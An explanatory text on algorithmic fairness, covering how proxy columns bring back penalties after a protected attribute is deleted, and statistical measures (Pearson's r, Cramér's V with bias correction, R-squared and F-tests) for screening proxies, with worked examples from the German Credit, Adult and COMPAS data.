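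Ceccon and colleagues created under-representation by removing 0% to 100% of the disadvantaged group's rows from the training data. They created label bias by changing 0% to 100% of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They measured proxy strength as the AUC of a classifier trained to predict the protected attribute from the other columns. They repeated each experiment ten times.

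Their main fairness measure is the gap in true positive rates, also known as equal opportunity. It compares how often the model gives a favourable prediction to people in each group who actually have that outcome. If the model correctly identifies 61% of high-earning men and 53% of high-earning women, the gap is 0.08. The table below gives the gaps for logistic regression, and for neural networks on the two image datasets. The COMPAS dataset contains records of criminal defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates their risk of reoffending. Folktables is the set of census tables that Ding and colleagues released.

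| Dataset and protected attribute | Proxy strength (AUC) | Gap, original training data | Gap, disadvantaged group removed | Gap, all its favourable labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Crime in US communities, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Folktables employment, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
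| German Credit, age (25 or under) | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Chest X-rays, gender | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

When Ceccon and colleagues removed the disadvantaged group from the training data, it usually made little difference. The gap grew by a statistically significant amount only for gender in Adult and in the X-rays. Flipping labels widened the gap far more. Relabelling only a fifth of the high-earning women in the training data as low earners raised the gap in Adult from 0.08 to 0.21, as much as removing every woman did.

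Flipping labels widened the gap between groups more where the proxies were strong. In Adult, flipping all of the women's favourable labels reduced the true positive rate for women from 53% to 5%, while the rate for men stayed at about 60%. Nearly the whole penalty fell on women even though the model had no gender column. In COMPAS, where the other columns reveal less about race, flipping all of the Black defendants' favourable labels reduced their true positive rate from 68% to 7%, but the rate for white defendants also fell, from 85% to 22%. The other columns did not separate the groups well enough to confine the harm to one of them, so the gap barely changed and the model became nearly useless for everybody. As in the linear formula, weak proxies reduce the gap by spreading the error across both groups.

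Strong proxies did little harm by themselves. The X-rays reveal gender almost perfectly, yet the gap with the original labels was only 0.01. This also fits the formula, in which the returning term, $bR^2$, is zero when $b$ is zero, however large $R^2$ is.

Eight comparisons across very different datasets could produce such a pattern by accident, so Ceccon and colleagues also varied the proxies within a dataset. They repeatedly removed the column most correlated with the protected attribute and retrained the models, until the remaining columns predicted the attribute no better than chance. As the proxies weakened, flipping labels widened the gap less, especially in Adult. Deleting proxies can therefore help when labels are biased, but it also removes useful information.

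Ceccon and colleagues report that when a fifth of the favourable labels are wrong, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data completely can be better. This conclusion needs more caution because, although the gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight comparisons, most differences were well within the variation between repetitions. In German Credit, for example, the difference was 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.17. The difference was clearest for marital status in Adult.

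Corbett-Davies and Goel give a reason why leaving a group out might matter so little. If the protected attribute adds no information beyond the other columns, the features relate to the outcome in the same way in both groups, and a model can learn that relation from one group alone. Representative data matter most when that relation differs between groups. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their own result to justify neglecting inclusion, and recommend saving scarce, good data on disadvantaged groups for testing models. They treat the original labels as unbiased, although Adult and COMPAS may already contain label bias. They also flip labels at random, while real prejudice may affect some members of a group more than others.

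### Fairness methods that shift influence

*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) examines how several methods of removing bias affect a model's use of the remaining columns. In its example, a lender's clerks set interest rates by salary and race and ignore zip code. Race and zip code have a correlation of $r$, and neither is related to salary. A model trained on these rates without the race column gives zip code a weight of $r$ times the old race penalty. The groups' zip codes differ by only a fraction $r$ of their difference in race, so the average gap in rates that returns is proportional to $r^2$. The paper calls this induced discrimination, because deleting the race column makes the model use zip codes, which the clerks ignored.

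Their remedy, like Žliobaitė's, is to keep the protected column while fitting the model and neutralise it afterwards. The full model predicts each person's outcome under every value of the protected attribute, and the final score is the average of these predictions, weighted by how common each value is. In a linear model, this replaces $bz$ with the same constant for everyone. The weights on the other columns don't change, so none of them absorbs the protected attribute's effect.

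Grabowicz and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training, deletion of the protected attribute and three published types of fairness method. One type changes the weights of the training rows, another adjusts the predictions after training, and a third trains the model under a constraint, such as equal rates of favourable predictions for both groups. In their first simulation, the outcome depended on two features and the protected attribute. Deleting the attribute increased the influence of the feature that correlated with it, and the increase grew with the correlation.

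The second simulation contained no discrimination. The outcome depended on one feature, which had a correlation of 0.5 with the protected attribute. Another feature had no effect on the outcome, but the constrained methods still used it more as its correlation with the protected attribute rose. A constraint limits how far the model can use the relevant feature, because that feature produces a gap between the groups. By using the irrelevant feature to offset the gap, the model can rely more heavily on the relevant one and predict better. People then gain or lose because of a trait that is irrelevant to the decision. Grabowicz and colleagues mention that constraints of this kind could harm women with short hair or programming skills, because those traits are more common among men.

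Similar shifts appear in COMPAS, German Credit and Adult. Most of the published methods produced smaller gaps in favourable predictions than the averaging method, but they either used the protected attribute directly or changed the influence of at least one of the two columns most correlated with it (in Adult, one of these is "Husband"). Whether these shifts are a fault depends on the aim. Someone who wants equal rates of favourable predictions may accept them, because the averaging method leaves the gap due to the features untouched.

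The simulations are better evidence than the real tables. The German Credit test uses sex, which the table does not reliably record, and Grabowicz and colleagues removed 500 African-American defendants who had not reoffended from the COMPAS data to make the racial bias clearer. All the models were simple logistic regressions. The averaging method depends on estimating the penalty correctly, and the estimate can be wrong if the table leaves out something that affects the decision. If discrimination has affected a feature such as salary, the lender must correct that feature first.

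### When deletion harms the group it should protect

So far $b$ has been a prejudice in the labels, so the less of it returns, the better. When $b$ is a real difference in the outcome between groups, the calculation is the same, but it is better for more of $b$ to return.

In many American jurisdictions, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, ages and patterns of substance use, according to research that Corbett-Davies and Goel cite. They examined COMPAS scores, which run from 1 to 10 and do not take gender into account, for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who scored seven, fewer than 50% of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women who scored seven reoffended about as often as men who scored five, and this two-point gap held across the scale.

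If a judge detained everyone above a given score, some women would stay in jail while men with a higher risk went free. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a rule that uses gender could detain fewer people, particularly women, and prevent just as much crime. They regard ignoring gender here as discrimination against women.

An online notebook, *Fairness by Gender*, quotes a similar result from the news organisation ProPublica, which collected the data. Among people whom COMPAS rated as high risk, 47.5% of the women and 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years. The absolute rates are probably too high, since *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrected ProPublica's two-year data and found that reoffenders begin to outnumber the others at a score of about 6.9, not 5.3.

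Suppose a linear model predicts reoffending from features other than gender, and women's true risk is 10 points lower than that of men with the same features. Leaving gender out overstates women's risk by $10(1-p)(1-R^2)$ points on average, where $p$ is the share of women, and understates men's by $10p(1-R^2)$. About 81% of the defendants in the COMPAS data are men, so if the features revealed nothing about gender ($R^2 = 0$), the model would overstate women's risk by 8.1 points and understate men's by 1.9. The error is larger for women because the smaller group's predictions move further toward the common average. Strong proxies would reduce both errors. Removing proxies helps when the labels are prejudiced, but here it would make the predictions worse.

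This argument assumes that the labels are equally accurate for both sexes. If the police were less likely to arrest women than men for the same offence, part of the apparent difference in risk would be label bias, and a model that used gender would preserve it. We cannot determine from the table alone how much of $b$ is real.

Wisconsin uses separate risk assessment tools for women and men. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court accepted the use of gender because it promotes accuracy, but did not rule on whether it could violate constitutional equal protection. Lending models can also be less accurate without gender. The fintechs in *Mindsets and Management* saw women repay more reliably than men, and if that holds for women and men with the same features, a credit model without gender will overstate women's risk. Sex is a protected attribute under US lending law, so an American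 lender cannot correct the error simply by putting the column back.

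## Pearson correlation and Cramér's V: comparing columns of the same type

The simplest search for proxies compares two columns at a time. The lender leaves gender and age out of the model but keeps them for testing, and scores every other column against each of the two. German Credit has 18 columns besides age and the one that combines sex with marital status, so this produces 36 scores. *A fuzzy-rough uncertainty measure to discover bias encoded explicitly or implicitly* (Nápoles and Koutsoviti Koumeri, 2021) reports all of them.

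The choice of measure depends on the types of the two columns. Nápoles and Koutsoviti Koumeri use Pearson's correlation for two numeric columns, Cramér's V for two nominal ones, and R-squared with a joint F-test for a mixed pair. For mixed pairs, Grau, Nápoles and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, instead group the numeric values with a clustering algorithm and then use V. Grouping discards the differences within each group, and they conclude that the measured bias can depend on whether a column is numeric or categorical.

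### Two numeric columns

Pearson's correlation coefficient, $r$, measures how closely two numeric columns follow a straight line. For columns $x$ and $y$ with averages $\bar x$ and $\bar y$,

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar x)^2 \, \sum (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

A row increases the numerator when its two values are both above or both below their column averages, and decreases it when one is above and the other below. The denominator scales the result to lie between −1 and 1. At −1 or 1, all the points lie on a straight line, and at 0 there is no straight-line trend.

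For example, five borrowers are aged 25, 35, 45, 55 and 65, and their time at their current address falls in bands 1, 3, 2, 1 and 3. The average age is 45 and the average band is 2. Multiplying each borrower's deviations from these two averages gives 20, −10, 0, −10 and 20, which add up to 20. The squared deviations add up to 1,000 for age and 4 for the bands, so $r = 20/\sqrt{4000}$, or about 0.32.

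In German Credit, the strongest correlation Nápoles and Koutsoviti Koumeri found between age and another numeric feature was 0.27, for "residence since", the time at the current address. The number of existing credits was next at 0.15, and the installment rate, loan amount and loan duration were all within 0.06 of zero.

A correlation of 0.27 means that a borrower one standard deviation older than average tends to be 0.27 standard deviations above average in time at the address. The square of the correlation, 0.073, is the share of variance in one column that a straight line in the other explains. This R-squared also determines how much of a penalty returns after deletion. If past scores had taken off one point for each year of age, and time at the address were the only other column, a linear model without age would bring back about 0.07 points of that penalty per year of age. Time at the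 address is a weak predictor of one person's age. If both columns followed bell curves, a borrower with a longer than median stay would be older than the median about 59% of the time.

The correlation could also have come about by chance in this particular sample. The usual test computes

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of rows. If the two columns had no correlation in the wider population, $t$ would lie outside ±1.96 in about 5% of large samples. For 0.27 and 1,000 rows, $t$ is 8.9, so chance is not a plausible explanation. For the five invented borrowers, $t$ is only 0.58, and with so few rows it would have to exceed 3.18. Their correlation is slightly stronger than the one in German Credit, but it is no evidence of anything.

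The test assumes roughly bell-shaped columns, a straight-line relationship and even scatter around the line. Nápoles and colleagues concede that German Credit meets none of these conditions. With a $t$ of 8.9, these violations are unlikely to change the conclusion that some association exists, though they could matter for a borderline result. The size of the correlation is less reliable for a different reason: "residence since" holds ranked bands, and $r$ treats the steps between them as equal when they may not be. Spearman's correlation suits such a column better because it applies the same formula to the ranks of the values, so it relies only on their order.

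### Two nominal columns

Categories such as "owns" and "rents" have no average, so Pearson's formula doesn't apply to them directly. Cramér's V instead starts with a contingency table, which counts the rows in each combination of categories. Here is an invented one for 200 borrowers.

| | Owns home | Rents | Lives rent-free | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50 | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| Men | 70 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
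| Total | 120 | 60 | 20 | 200 |

If housing had nothing to do with gender, each cell would hold its row total times its column total, divided by the number of rows. For women who own a home this expected count is $100 \times 120 / 200 = 60$. It is 30 for women who rent and 10 for women who live rent-free, and the men's expected counts are the same because the groups are equal in size. The chi-squared statistic adds up the gaps between the observed counts $O$ and the expected counts $E$:

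$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

The two home-owning cells contribute $10^2/60$ each, or 1.67. The two renting cells contribute $10^2/30$ each, or 3.33, and the rent-free cells contribute nothing. The total is 10.

A table with $k$ rows and $m$ columns has $(k-1)(m-1)$ degrees of freedom, here 2, which is also the average value of chi-squared when the two dataset columns are independent. With 2 degrees of freedom, chance alone produces a value above 5.99 in 5% of samples and a value of 10 or more in about 0.7%. These probabilities become unreliable when expected counts fall below about five, which happens easily when some categories are rare.

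Chi-squared grows with the number of rows, so it can't serve as a measure of strength. With ten times as many borrowers in the same proportions, it would be 100. Cramér's V removes the effect of size:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n \times \min(k-1,\, m-1)}}$$

Cramér's V runs from 0, for independent columns, to 1, when the column with more categories completely determines the other. Here $V = \sqrt{10/200}$, or 0.22, and it stays at 0.22 in the larger table. Nápoles and Koutsoviti Koumeri report almost the same value, 0.23, for gender and housing in German Credit, although they count as women the single men whom the old code table mislabelled.

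When the protected attribute has two groups, $V^2$ is the share of its variance that a column's categories explain. For housing, women make up 42% of the owners, 67% of the renters and half of the people living rent-free. Predicting gender from these shares explains 5% of its variance, so $V^2$ is 0.05. This is also the share of an old gender penalty that the column can bring back by itself. With a penalty of 10 points, housing would bring back half a point. Guessing "woman" for every renter, "man" for every owner and at random for the rest would be right 60% of the time.

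If the second column also has only two categories, V equals the size of Pearson's correlation between the columns coded as 0 and 1.

V has no sign and doesn't show which category contributes most to the association. The individual cells do show this, and in the invented table the renters account for two thirds of the chi-squared. V also loses some of the information in a ranked column because it ignores order. Shuffling the labels of the savings bands would leave it unchanged.

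### The associations in Adult

Adult's sex column is more reliable than the one in German Credit, and the associations are much stronger.

| Columns in Adult | Cramér's V |
|---|---|
| Sex and relationship | 0.65 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.46 |
| Sex and occupation | 0.42 |
| Race and native country | 0.41 |

*Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (2020) gives a Cramér's V of 0.650 for relationship and 0.435 for occupation. Leaving out people whose occupation is missing gives about 0.435 for occupation, while treating "unknown" as a separate category lowers it to about 0.42.

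The squared values are easier to interpret. Marital status can bring back 21% of a gender penalty and occupation about 18%, compared with the 42% calculated earlier for relationship. Adding these shares would double-count, because relationship and marital status contain largely the same information.

The figure for marital status is surprisingly high because husbands outnumber wives by more than eight to one in Adult, whereas about as many women as men are married in the general population. Associations like this depend on how a table's rows were selected. A lender with as many wives as husbands among its customers would find a much weaker link, so it can't use Adult's figures to decide which of its own columns are proxies.

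*Leakage of Dataset Properties* also tested what such associations can reveal. Several organisations train a model together on their combined data, and one of them tries to learn the proportion of men and women in another's records using only queries to the finished model. With five possible proportions, guessing would be right 20% of the time. Even with gender removed from the Adult dataset, the attack on a logistic regression was right 44% to 59% of the time. The attack recovers facts about a whole dataset, not individuals, but it shows that a trained model can retain information about gender from the remaining columns.

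The value for race and native country needs a different reading because race has five groups in Adult. V then summarises five separate questions, one for each group. Let $p_g$ be the share of group $g$ in the table, $G$ the number of groups, and $R_g^2$ the share of variance in membership of that group that the column explains. As long as the protected attribute has no more categories than the other column,

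$$V^2 = \sum_g \frac{1-p_g}{G-1}\,R_g^2$$

The weights add up to 1, and the largest group has the smallest weight, so Adult's White majority hardly affects the result and the small groups dominate it. The average can also hide a strong link to one group. Suppose a column explains 60% of the variance in membership of one of five equally large groups and 5% for each of the others. Then $V^2$ is 0.16 and V is 0.40. A column that explains 16% for every group has the same V but doesn't come close to identifying anyone. Screening for race should therefore also include a separate score for each group.

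### Significance and effect size

A significance test gives a p-value, which is the probability of finding an association at least as strong as the observed one in a sample of the same size if the true association were zero. A small p-value is evidence that the association is not exactly zero, while an effect size, such as $r$ or V, measures how strong it is.

With enough rows, almost any association becomes statistically significant. In a table of 1,000 rows, a correlation needs to be about 0.06 to pass the usual 5% test, but with Adult's 48,842 rows, 0.009 is enough. A correlation that small explains less than 0.01% of the variance, and the column would bring back less than a thousandth of a point of a 10-point penalty. A lender that removed every significantly associated column from a large table might remove all of them.

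Nápoles and Koutsoviti Koumeri mark significant values with an asterisk and read "0.03*" as no correlation "with high confidence". But the asterisk is evidence against an association of exactly zero, even though the measured value is small. To show that an association is negligible, one needs a confidence interval that contains only negligible values. For age and "residence since", the 95% interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.33, which excludes both a trivial association and a very strong one.

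A small table has the opposite problem. *Hidden Correlations*, a guide in the documentation of the FairLens software library, gives an example with two men, who have scores of 50 and 60, and two women, who have scores of 80 and 90. The guide says that the function detects the link between score and gender, but the printed output is empty, probably because of a cut-off on the p-value. FairLens compares a numeric column with a nominal one using the Kruskal-Wallis test, which is based on ranks. For these four rows the test gives a p-value of 0.12, just over the default limit of 0.1, although the score separates the two genders perfectly. In the guide's second example, ties in the data lower the p-value to 0.08, and the function reports the link.

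Screening many columns adds false alarms. If none of the 36 scores for German Credit reflected a real association, testing each at the 5% level would still flag about two on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.0014 here, but it also misses more of the weak associations that are real.

Regulators and auditors of lending make the same distinction when they compare outcomes between groups. The law firm Relman Colfax, which acted as independent monitor of the lender Upstart, requires a disparity to be both statistically and practically significant. In a hypothetical example in its report, an alternative model raises the approval rate of Black applicants from 68% to 88% of the rate for white applicants, but lowers the approval rate of women from 99% to 98% of the rate for men. If any statistically significant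 worsening ruled out a model, the lender might have to reject this better model because of the one-point drop for women.

### Why V is above zero by chance

When two columns are unrelated, chance deviations in Pearson's $r$ average out to zero because $r$ can be positive or negative. V can't be negative, so every chance difference between the categories raises it, and more categories produce more such differences.

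The size of this effect follows from the average of chi-squared. For independent columns the average is the number of degrees of freedom, so the typical value of V against a two-group attribute is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{m-1}{n}}$$

for a column with $m$ categories. A ten-category column in 1,000 rows gets $\sqrt{9/1000}$, or about 0.095, without any relation to gender. (This is the root of the average square. The plain average of V is slightly lower, about 0.092.) A table of 41 countries and five racial groups has 160 degrees of freedom, so in 1,000 rows it would typically show a V of 0.20 by chance. Adult is large enough to bring the same figure down to 0.03, and its 0.41 is real.

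In the extreme case, a customer number left in the data by mistake has a V of exactly 1 with gender, even though it is useless for guessing the next applicant's gender. This happens because each number is a category containing only one person, and therefore only one gender.

Bergsma, in *A bias-correction for Cramér's and Tschuprow's*, proposes subtracting the part that chance would produce:

$$\tilde\varphi^2 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\chi^2}{n} - \frac{(k-1)(m-1)}{n-1}\right)$$

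The corrected V is the square root of this quantity divided by the smaller of $\tilde k - 1$ and $\tilde m - 1$, where $\tilde k = k - (k-1)^2/(n-1)$ and $\tilde m$ has the same form. With 1,000 rows and few categories, $\tilde k$ and $\tilde m$ are very close to $k$ and $m$, so nearly all the change comes from the subtraction. For the customer number, the result of the subtraction is zero.

The loan purpose column in German Credit has ten categories in use, and its published V with gender is 0.15. Squaring V gives 0.0225, the share of variance in gender that the column seems to explain. An unrelated column with ten categories would show, on average, $9/999$, or 0.0090, which is two fifths of that share. Subtracting it leaves 0.0135, which gives a corrected V of about 0.12. The association is still significant at the 5% level, because chi-squared is about 22.5 and the threshold is 16.9. The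 same calculation on other published values gives the following.

| Column, compared with gender | Categories | Published V | Typical V by chance | Corrected V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 3 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Time with present employer | 5 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Loan purpose | 10 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Job | 4 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Savings | 5 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Checking account | 4 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0 |

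The correction barely changes the strong associations and removes most or all of the weakest ones. In simulations, Bergsma found that the corrected V performs better than the plain V for tables larger than two by two, and that its advantage grows with larger tables and smaller samples. For two-by-two tables, the two perform about equally well. Because the correction replaces negative results with zero, the corrected value still averages slightly above zero for unrelated columns.

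Software doesn't always apply the bias correction, so two analysts can report different values of V for the same columns. The database system ClickHouse, for instance, has both a corrected function, *cramersVBiasCorrected*, and a plain version that its documentation calls potentially "heavily biased". A published V is hard to interpret without the number of rows, the number of categories and the formula.

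### Where to draw the line

A screen also needs a cut-off above which a column counts as a proxy. FairLens defaults to 0.75 for the association and 0.1 for the p-value, while ehrapy, a toolkit for health records, uses 0.5 for the association. Both association cut-offs are high. None of the four Adult associations in the table above reaches 0.75, so a user relying on that cut-off would conclude that "relationship" is not a proxy for sex. In German Credit, the published scores for age and gender are far below both cut-offs.

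A column with a V of 0.74 passes the FairLens limit but could bring back 55% of a gender penalty, according to the formula for returning penalties. One just under 0.5 could bring back almost a quarter. The limits may still be useful for finding columns that nearly duplicate a protected attribute, but passing them is not evidence that a column is harmless.

The ehrapy function's results for nominal columns also depend on how the categories are encoded, as its documentation warns. By default it computes Spearman's correlation, so the user must first turn the categories into numbers. In the invented housing table, numbering the categories alphabetically (free, own, rent) gives a correlation of 0.18 with gender, while numbering them in the order own, free, rent gives 0.22. The function also calculates p-values with a Bonferroni correction, but its list of suspicious pairs depends only on the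 size of the correlation.

Researchers set their limits just as informally. *Leakage of Dataset Properties* treats columns with a V of 0.09 or 0.13 as uncorrelated. Nápoles and Koutsoviti Koumeri let experts in the relevant field decide what counts as "strong" or "weak". They still find it concerning that a person could roughly infer age from the columns most strongly linked to it, which are time at the address and time with the employer.

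Lenders have no official threshold either. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) reports interviews with 35 people who work on fair lending, one of whom said that regulators offer "no concrete, crispy, guidance" on testing whether a model's outcomes differ between groups, where firms choose their own limits. On screening individual columns, Sharma cites the same interviews as evidence that many institutions sort variables into green, yellow and red lists, and adds that nobody has shown how to set thresholds that work for every group. In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias but, as Ceccon and colleagues point out, doesn't specify a method.

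Relman Colfax does use fixed limits for outcomes. It treats a difference in interest rates as practically significant if the groups' averages are more than 0.30 standard deviations apart, and a difference in approvals if one group's approval rate is below 90% of the other's. For two groups of equal size, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15. The ehrapy limit of 0.5 corresponds to a gap of about 1.15 standard deviations, and the FairLens limit of 0.75 to about 2.3. A large gap in an input may lead to only a small gap in the outcome if the model gives that input little weight. Still, a lender that investigates small gaps in its interest rates would have little reason to ignore gaps several times larger in the columns used to set them.

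There are two less arbitrary ways to choose a limit. Sharma suggests using accepted columns as reference points. Credit scores differ between demographic groups, yet lenders and regulators accept them, which sets a precedent for accepting any column that reveals no more than a credit score does. This approach is consistent, but it repeats any mistake in the precedent. The other way is to start from the harm a lender would tolerate. A lender that would tolerate the return of one point from a 10-point penalty needs an R-squared of at most 0.1, which means a V of at most 0.32. By that standard, relationship, marital status and occupation in Adult need attention, and housing in German Credit does not.

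Even this limit applies to only one column at a time. Ten yes/no columns with a V of 0.2 each would all pass, but if they were unrelated to one another, together they would explain 40% of the variance in gender and return four of the ten points.

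## R-squared and the joint F-test: comparing a numeric column with a nominal one

A lender who wants to know whether housing reveals age has to compare a numeric column with a categorical one. Pearson's correlation requires two numeric columns and Cramér's V requires two categorical ones, so neither applies directly. When age is the protected attribute, this problem affects 13 of the other 19 columns in German Credit. The usual solution is to regress the numeric column on the categories.

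### Regression on categories

Nine invented borrowers are enough to show the calculation.

| Housing | Ages | Average age |
|---|---|---|
| Rents | 20, 30, 40 | 30 |
| Owns home | 30, 40, 50 | 40 |
| Lives rent-free | 40, 50, 60 | 50 |

A regression needs numbers, so the analyst replaces the housing column with indicator columns, each of which is 1 for borrowers in one category and 0 for everyone else. Three categories need only two indicators, because a borrower with 0 in both must belong to the remaining one, the reference category. With renters as the reference, least squares gives

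$$\text{age} = 30 + 10 \times \text{own} + 20 \times \text{free}$$

The prediction for each borrower is simply the average age in their category. R-squared is the variance of these predictions divided by the variance of the ages themselves, or the variance between categories over the total variance:

$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar y_g - \bar y)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

Here $n_g$ and $\bar y_g$ are the number of borrowers and the average age in category $g$, and $\bar y$ is the overall average, 40. The squared deviations of the nine ages from 40 add up to 1,200. Replacing every age with its category average reduces this sum to 600, so R-squared is 600/1,200 = 0.5. The other half of the variance lies within the categories, since a renter may be 20 or 40.

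The same R-squared determines how much of a penalty returns after the protected column is deleted. If past scores had taken off one point for each year of age, a model trained on them with housing as its only column would still take off half a point per year.

### Why one test covers all the categories

Regression software prints a separate significance test for each indicator, but each test only compares that category with the reference. With renters as the reference, the coefficient for living rent-free has a $t$ of 2.449, just above the 5% threshold of 2.447 for nine borrowers and three categories. With owners as the reference, the two coefficients are −10 and 10, and neither has a $t$ close to the threshold. The data and the predictions are identical in both versions, so an analyst could make the finding appear or disappear by changing the reference. With more categories, there are also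 more pairs to compare (ten for five categories), and each pair adds a chance of a false alarm.

The joint F-test avoids both problems by testing whether all the category coefficients are zero at once, which would mean that every category has the same average age. For $k$ categories and $n$ rows,

$$F = \frac{R^2/(k-1)}{(1-R^2)/(n-k)}$$

The numerator is the explained variance per indicator, and the denominator is the unexplained variance per remaining degree of freedom. If the categories don't differ in the wider population, F is about 1 on average. For the nine borrowers, F is $(0.5/2)/(0.5/6) = 3$, whichever category is the reference. This is below the 5% threshold of 5.14, so nine people are too few to rule out chance, even though housing explains half the variance in their ages.

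### Age and employment in German Credit

The German Credit column "employment since" has five categories: unemployed, less than one year with the present employer, one to four years, four to seven years, and seven years or more. Nápoles and Koutsoviti Koumeri report an R-squared of 0.17 between this column and age. With 1,000 rows,

$$F = \frac{0.17/4}{0.83/995} \approx 51$$

The F of 51 is far above the 5% threshold of about 2.4, so chance is not a plausible explanation, even though the F-test assumes that ages vary equally within every category, which may not hold here.

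The association is moderate, because 83% of the variance in age lies within the employment categories. In a table this large, the threshold of 2.4 corresponds to an R-squared of only 0.0095. A five-category column that explained 1% of the variance in age would pass the test, even though an unrelated column would explain 0.4% on average.

In 1,000 rows, an R-squared above 0.0038 is significant for a two-group column such as gender, so any value that rounds to 0.01 is too. The published table gives 0.01 between gender and each of four numeric columns, but marks only loan amount and the number of existing credits as significant. The missing asterisks for loan duration and installment rate are probably mistakes.

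### Three measures under one name

Nápoles and colleagues put Pearson's $r$, Cramér's V and R-squared for all the columns of German Credit into one matrix, and use its values as weights in a simulation of how bias spreads between columns. They call all three measures "correlation" for simplicity, and justify combining them by saying that they are conceptually similar and all based on Pearson's coefficient.

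R-squared can't be compared directly with the other measures in the matrix because it is squared and they are not. Squaring makes any number between 0 and 1 smaller, so two numeric columns with a correlation of 0.30 enter the matrix as 0.30, while an equally strong pair of one numeric and one nominal column enters as 0.09.

On a common scale, housing is more closely linked to age than to gender, although its entry is 0.09 with age and 0.23 with gender. The age entry is an R-squared, and its square root, 0.30, is larger than the V of 0.23 for gender. Housing explains 9% of the variance in age and about 5% of the variance in the recorded gender.

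Putting every value for age on the scale of a correlation also changes the ranking of the columns.

| Column, compared with age | Measure | Published value | On the scale of a correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with present employer | R-squared | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Housing | R-squared | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Time at current address | $r$ | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Property | R-squared | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Credit history | R-squared | 0.03 | 0.17 |
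| Gender | R-squared | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Existing credits | $r$ | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Telephone | R-squared | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The square roots are approximate because the published values have only two decimals. An entry published as 0.03 could have a square root anywhere from 0.16 to 0.19. The main changes are much larger than this rounding error. Time at the current address has the largest entry in the matrix, but time with the employer is the strongest proxy for age in the table. Under the one-point-per-year penalty, time with the employer would bring back 0.17 points per year and time at the address only 0.07.

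The mixed scale also affected later steps. For a simulation about age, Nápoles and colleagues selected three columns that correlate strongly with it: time with the employer, time at the address and existing credits. They left out housing, which explains four times as much of the variance in age as existing credits do. Nápoles and Koutsoviti Koumeri define implicit bias as the largest absolute correlation between a protected column and an unprotected one. By that definition, their figures give 0.27 for age and 0.23 for gender. On a common scale, the value for age is 0.41, nearly twice that for gender.

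The way a table stores a column can also decide which measure it gets. Time at the address and time with the employer are both bands of years, but the 1994 description of German Credit lists the first as numerical and the second as categorical. Nápoles and colleagues follow that description. If they had treated time at the address as nominal too, its entry could have been as low as 0.07 instead of 0.27 on the same data.

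### Three ways to get a common scale

The simplest fix is to use the correlation ratio, $\eta$, the square root of R-squared, as in the last column of the table above. Like V, it runs from 0 to 1, has no sign and ignores any order among the categories. Chance also inflates it, so an unrelated column with five categories would typically have an $\eta$ of about 0.06 in 1,000 rows.

The correlation ratio is harder to interpret when the protected attribute is the nominal column and has more than two groups. Its square is then the share of the variance in, say, income that lies between racial groups, and a lender wants to know how well income reveals race. If $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the table and $r_g$ is the correlation between income and membership of that group,

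$$\eta^2 = \sum_g (1-p_g)\,r_g^2$$

Suppose four groups are the same size. Two have an average income above the overall average, and two are the same distance below it. If income explains 5% of the variance in membership of each group, $\eta^2$ is 0.15 and $\eta$ is 0.39. A nominal column that explained the same 5% for each group would have a V of 0.22. With more than two groups, $\eta^2$ must be divided by the number of groups minus one before $\eta$ can be compared with V.

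For a protected attribute with two groups, the analyst can code the groups as 0 and 1 and use Pearson's formula. The result is called the point-biserial correlation. It equals the gap between the two group averages, measured in standard deviations of the whole column, times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of one group. Squaring the correlation gives the R-squared from the regression, but the correlation also has a sign, which shows which group has the higher average. In German Credit, the R-squared of 0.03 between age and recorded gender corresponds to a point-biserial correlation of about 0.17 and a gap in average age of about 0.37 standard deviations. The same gap gives a smaller correlation when one group is small. For example, a gap of half a standard deviation gives 0.25 for two equal groups but 0.11 if one group makes up 5% of the rows.

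Grau and colleagues avoid R-squared by grouping the numeric values with fuzzy c-means, which lets a value belong partly to several clusters, and then using V. They normally try two to ten clusters and keep the version whose clusters overlap least. Nobody has to decide by hand who counts as young, and the matrix no longer contains squared values. The entry for age and time with the employer is now a V of 0.37, where before it was 0.17.

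Most of their values are lower than the correlation ratios, because grouping loses information. For housing and age they report 0.21, where the correlation ratio is 0.30. Housing's association with gender is 0.23, so grouping age reverses which of the two is more strongly associated with housing. A loss of that size is unsurprising, because splitting a numeric column that follows a bell curve at the median multiplies its correlation with another column by about 0.80. If the split leaves a fifth of the people on one side, the factor is about 0.70.

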